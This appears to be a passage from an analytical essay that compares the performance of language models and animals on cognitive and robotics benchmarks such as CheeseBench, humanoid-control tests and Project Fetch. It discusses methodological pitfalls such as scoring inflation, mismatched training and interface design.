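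*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) removes most of the difficulty of steering by turning nine classic rodent experiments into grids of text characters. An arrow marks the agent, which can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. The model may also keep notes of up to 500 characters. Every task has the same instructions, which state that the model is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as it can. They include general advice, such as repeating whatever earned a reward, but do not describe the tasks or their goals.

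| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% | 5 |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% | 5 |
| Star maze | Reach the right one of five arms | 80% | 10 |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm | 80% | 4 |
| Radial arm maze | Empty four baited arms out of eight without revisiting any | 70% | 6 |
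| Delayed non-match | After a delay, choose the option that was not shown before | 80% | 30 |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever | 90% | 5 |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments when a signal warns of a shock | 70% | 5 |
| Place preference | Prefer the chamber where rewards occurred | 75% | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 78.9% for the rodents and 38.0% for a program that moved at random. Three other models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored above the rodents. The best model that anyone can download and run scored 68.0%.

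Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.7 solved the radial arm maze every time, while the downloadable models had solved it at most 10% of the time. In the shuttle box, most of the leading models succeeded in only 10 to 40% of trials, but a much weaker model reached 95%, and a simple program that stored the value of each action in a table reached 100%. The same program scored zero in all the spatial mazes, so its skill was narrow in the way that animals' skills are according to premise 2.

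The rodent average of 78.9% is much less precise than it looks. It combines nine estimates that Bugaud made from published learning curves, which recorded measures such as how far a mouse swam before it found the platform. From these he estimated how often a trained animal would have met a pass mark, and he describes the results as "order-of-magnitude reference points". Nobody tested mice on these tasks and counted successes in the same way. The shuttle-box figure comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Sedentary rats reached about 53%, and using their result would lower the average to 77.0%.

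The scoring also favours the model. Bugaud drew each task in three ways (as a map from above, as a close-up of the agent's surroundings and as a rough view in perspective), ran ten trials with each and counted only the best of the three results. Taking the best of three raises a score even if the display makes no difference. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time with every display will average about 82% on its best set of ten trials, because at least one of the three sets will usually beat 70% by chance. According to Bugaud, counting only the map from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. If that applies to Opus 4.7, its score would be between about 72% and 82%, which is level with the rodents.

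Some tasks also became easier when they were converted to text. In the water maze, a mouse cannot see the platform and has to remember its position relative to landmarks around the pool. The text map shows the platform as a symbol, and the star maze marks its goal too. A path-finding program that heads for the symbol in the water maze succeeds every time, so a model's success there is weak evidence of spatial memory.

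The interface also affects scores. In separate tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57% when its record of past moves went back only one step, and 20% when it had to choose 16 actions at a time. But Bugaud ran each variant only once, with 15 trials per task, and scores ranged from 31% to 47% across runs with what appear to be the same standard settings, so some of the gap between 20% and 57% is probably due to chance. Bugaud concludes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface.

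Differences in prior experience give each side an advantage. The rodent figures describe animals at the end of their training, while the models started each task without practice. But the models have probably learned from many of the descriptions of these mazes that scientists have written over decades. A model told that it is in a behavioural experiment may therefore recognise an eight-armed maze, whereas a mouse cannot on its first day. CheeseBench is good evidence that a language model can find out what an unexplained apparatus rewards, but it cannot show whether the model does so better than a mouse.

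### Controlling a body

In a text maze, "forward" always moves the agent exactly one square, whereas a real mouse has to coordinate four legs on whatever surface it meets, and does so with little apparent effort. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested how well language models can coordinate a robot's limbs. None of the models could get a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor by controlling its joints. The best models did keep a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, using control programs they had written.

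Even these results depended on pausing the simulation while the models computed each command. Balancing a robot in real time requires about 83 commands per second, but the models needed between 2.5 and 5 seconds for each one. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can work out the right movement, but not whether it can do so fast enough to act in real time, as every animal must.

Evolution prepared foals to stand within a few hours of birth, while balancing a humanoid robot is very different from most of a language model's training. So if a foal stands and a language model fails to balance the robot, this does not show that the foal handles unfamiliar situations better. To compare how well they generalise, we would have to give the foal an equally unfamiliar body.

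Berman and colleagues included one task that was new to every model, a kind of pinball in which the player must keep a ball in the air. Older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts. The newer ones improved much more on later attempts, so they seem to be better at learning from their mistakes.

Results have improved a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and factory tasks with a simulated humanoid, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. The robot had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of the ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different rooms and could carry forward only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and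 details, so this was a fairly demanding test of transfer.

Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal each time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and the other 21 came from 60 attempts at the remaining six tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Handling soft cloth and slippery dishes seems to be much harder for the models than adding on an abacus.

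Real robots show a similar pattern. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models used a two-armed robot to attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, up from 19.6% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a firm that evaluates robots, looks at five benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the best system succeeds in four attempts out of five or more. Within three months, their share grew from 25% to 43%. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

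How the models achieve these results matters for premise 5. Engineers usually teach a robot a chore by demonstration. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person operates the robot remotely to perform the chore hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. In Ngo's terms, this is the task-based approach, whereas a language model that plays the piano after five practice attempts is much closer to the generalisation-based approach.

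In October, four leading language models still did worse than a specialised robot controller on the RoboColiseum test at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. They did better than specialised controllers at following instructions and judging where things were. By late November, language models held the top two places in Playground's overall index, ahead of every system designed for robots.

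None of these scores comes with a human baseline. An experiment from August 2025 provides one. Two teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and only one team could ask Claude for help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave most of the work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Claude took less than 10 minutes, the team that had used an earlier Claude took 181 minutes, and the other team took 361 minutes.

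Those tasks mostly involved connecting sensors and writing programs, which language models are already good at. To move the ball, people with a hand-held controller learned to nudge it gently back to the start and to correct it when it rolled off course. Claude's program got the robot behind the ball but could not control where the ball went. The employees' programs could not either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Claude was therefore far ahead of the employees on the earlier tasks, but at programming the robot to move the ball it was level with them and behind an expert. Saying only that it was "20 times faster than people" would leave out the results with the ball.

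### Ayumu and the students

Practice can reverse the result of a comparison. Ayumu, a highly trained young chimpanzee, beat university students at a memory task, but his advantage disappeared when students had equivalent training. In the task, numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

The original experiment showed that this chimpanzee could do something that untrained students could not, but it was a mistake to treat a difference in training as a difference between species. Comparisons with AI carry the same risk. The people in the robot-dog experiment were beginners, as was the one person who set the first human score for the simulated vending machine. A model may have had far more training on similar tasks than any of them.

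Even with equal practice on the test, the two groups differ in earlier experience. The students had used numerals since childhood, while a chimpanzee has to learn from experimenters what they mean. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that the chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals grew, even when nothing covered them. Part of their difficulty was therefore in ordering numbers such as 12 and 16, rather than in remembering where they had been.

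To measure memory, researchers have to compare scores on the same task with and without the need to remember. Suppose a chimpanzee gets 60% of sequences right when the numerals stay visible and 45% when squares cover them. Covering the numerals lowered its score by only 15 points, but someone who saw only the 45% might conclude that its memory fails more than half the time. In Animal-AI, researchers could have told how many of a model's failures on level 8 were failures of memory if they had first tested it with the same walls and food that stayed in view.

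Researchers can't equalise subjects' lifetime experience, but they can count how much practice each subject gets and report its first attempt as well as its last. They may then be able to tell a learner that starts badly and improves quickly from one that already had the skill.

### The same information and a suitable interface

People and models should also know the same amount about a task before they start. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that small changes made when turning a psychology experiment into a prompt can systematically distort a comparison. They wrote one specification for each of 258 experiments and used it to generate both a web page for people and a prompt for models, with matching instructions, pictures and possible answers. Their scores measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not how good the answers are, but researchers could generate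 tests of ability from a single specification too.

A fair comparison should give animals and AI agents the same information relevant to the solution, but the format has to differ because a mouse cannot read a map made of text characters. CheeseBench does not meet this standard. Its overhead map shows the model the layout of a maze that a mouse has to discover by walking, and it leaves out smells and textures that a mouse could use to find its way.

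How a subject has to act in a test needs the same care, which is why Engelmann and colleagues let chimpanzees pull ropes attached to food containers instead of holding both hands under a forked tube. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, similarly changed the controls of a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easy test when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, and in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it guided the movements itself using camera images.

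In both cases, researchers replaced an awkward way of acting with one that suited the subject, and left the problem unchanged. The chimpanzee still had to allow for food in either container, and Astra still had to select the right object. A developer who adapts a harness to a model can have the same reason as a psychologist who lets an ape pull food through a trap tube instead of pushing it. ARC Prize made this kind of adaptation when it used a provider adapter to preserve GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves.

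Other adaptations give the agent part of the solution. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too clumsily to lift it. After the researchers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot easily with both arms. The hint helps diagnose the failure by showing that the model could carry out the lift and had only failed to work out where to hold the pot. But success with the hint does not count as solving the problem, just as a child who copies a hook that an adult has just made has not invented one.

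One way to tell the two kinds apart is to give the adapted test to something that lacks the ability being tested. Bugaud's path-finding program has no memory of landmarks but solves the text version of the water maze perfectly, so that version no longer tests that memory. Another way is to check whether the adaptation also helps with different problems. Preserving a model's memory helps in games with quite different rules, while advice about handles helps only with things that have handles.

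### Motivation and failure

An animal that is not hungry may ignore a puzzle it could solve. Language models do not get hungry, but their instructions and training also affect whether they try things. In CheeseBench, GPT-4.1 mostly stayed where it was, and it never solved the radial arm maze. If a rat did this, an experimenter would suspect fear or a full stomach before concluding that the rat had a poor memory. The experimenter could check by placing food in plain view a few steps away, and the same check would work for the model.

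Bugaud suggests that the leading models did badly in the shuttle box because they are more cautious about acting early, when the rewards are still hard to interpret. If he is right, they may have learned that the signal comes before the shock and still moved too late. Researchers could test this by asking a model to predict what will happen after each signal, which they cannot do with a rat. If a model predicts the shock correctly but stays put, it has learned the association and is failing to act on it.

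Blaming the equipment for a failure is risky, because that explanation can be used to defend any animal or machine. It is worth taking seriously if it leads to a new test that the subject passes, as when chimpanzees covered both exits of the larger forked tube that Warren and colleagues built. If the subject still fails after several reasonable changes to the equipment, but passes a control that requires everything except the ability in question, it is reasonable to conclude that the subject lacks that ability.

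The laundry test has not reached that point. The models may not understand how cloth behaves, or the simulated hands may be too crude to hold it. Artificial Analysis could find out by having people operate the same robot, with the same camera and controls, after the same five practice attempts. If people got the clothes into the machine, the models would lack something that people have, but if people failed too, the score would reflect the hands more than the models. People already operate real robots by remote control to record demonstrations of chores, so the robots' bodies are good enough for at least those chores.
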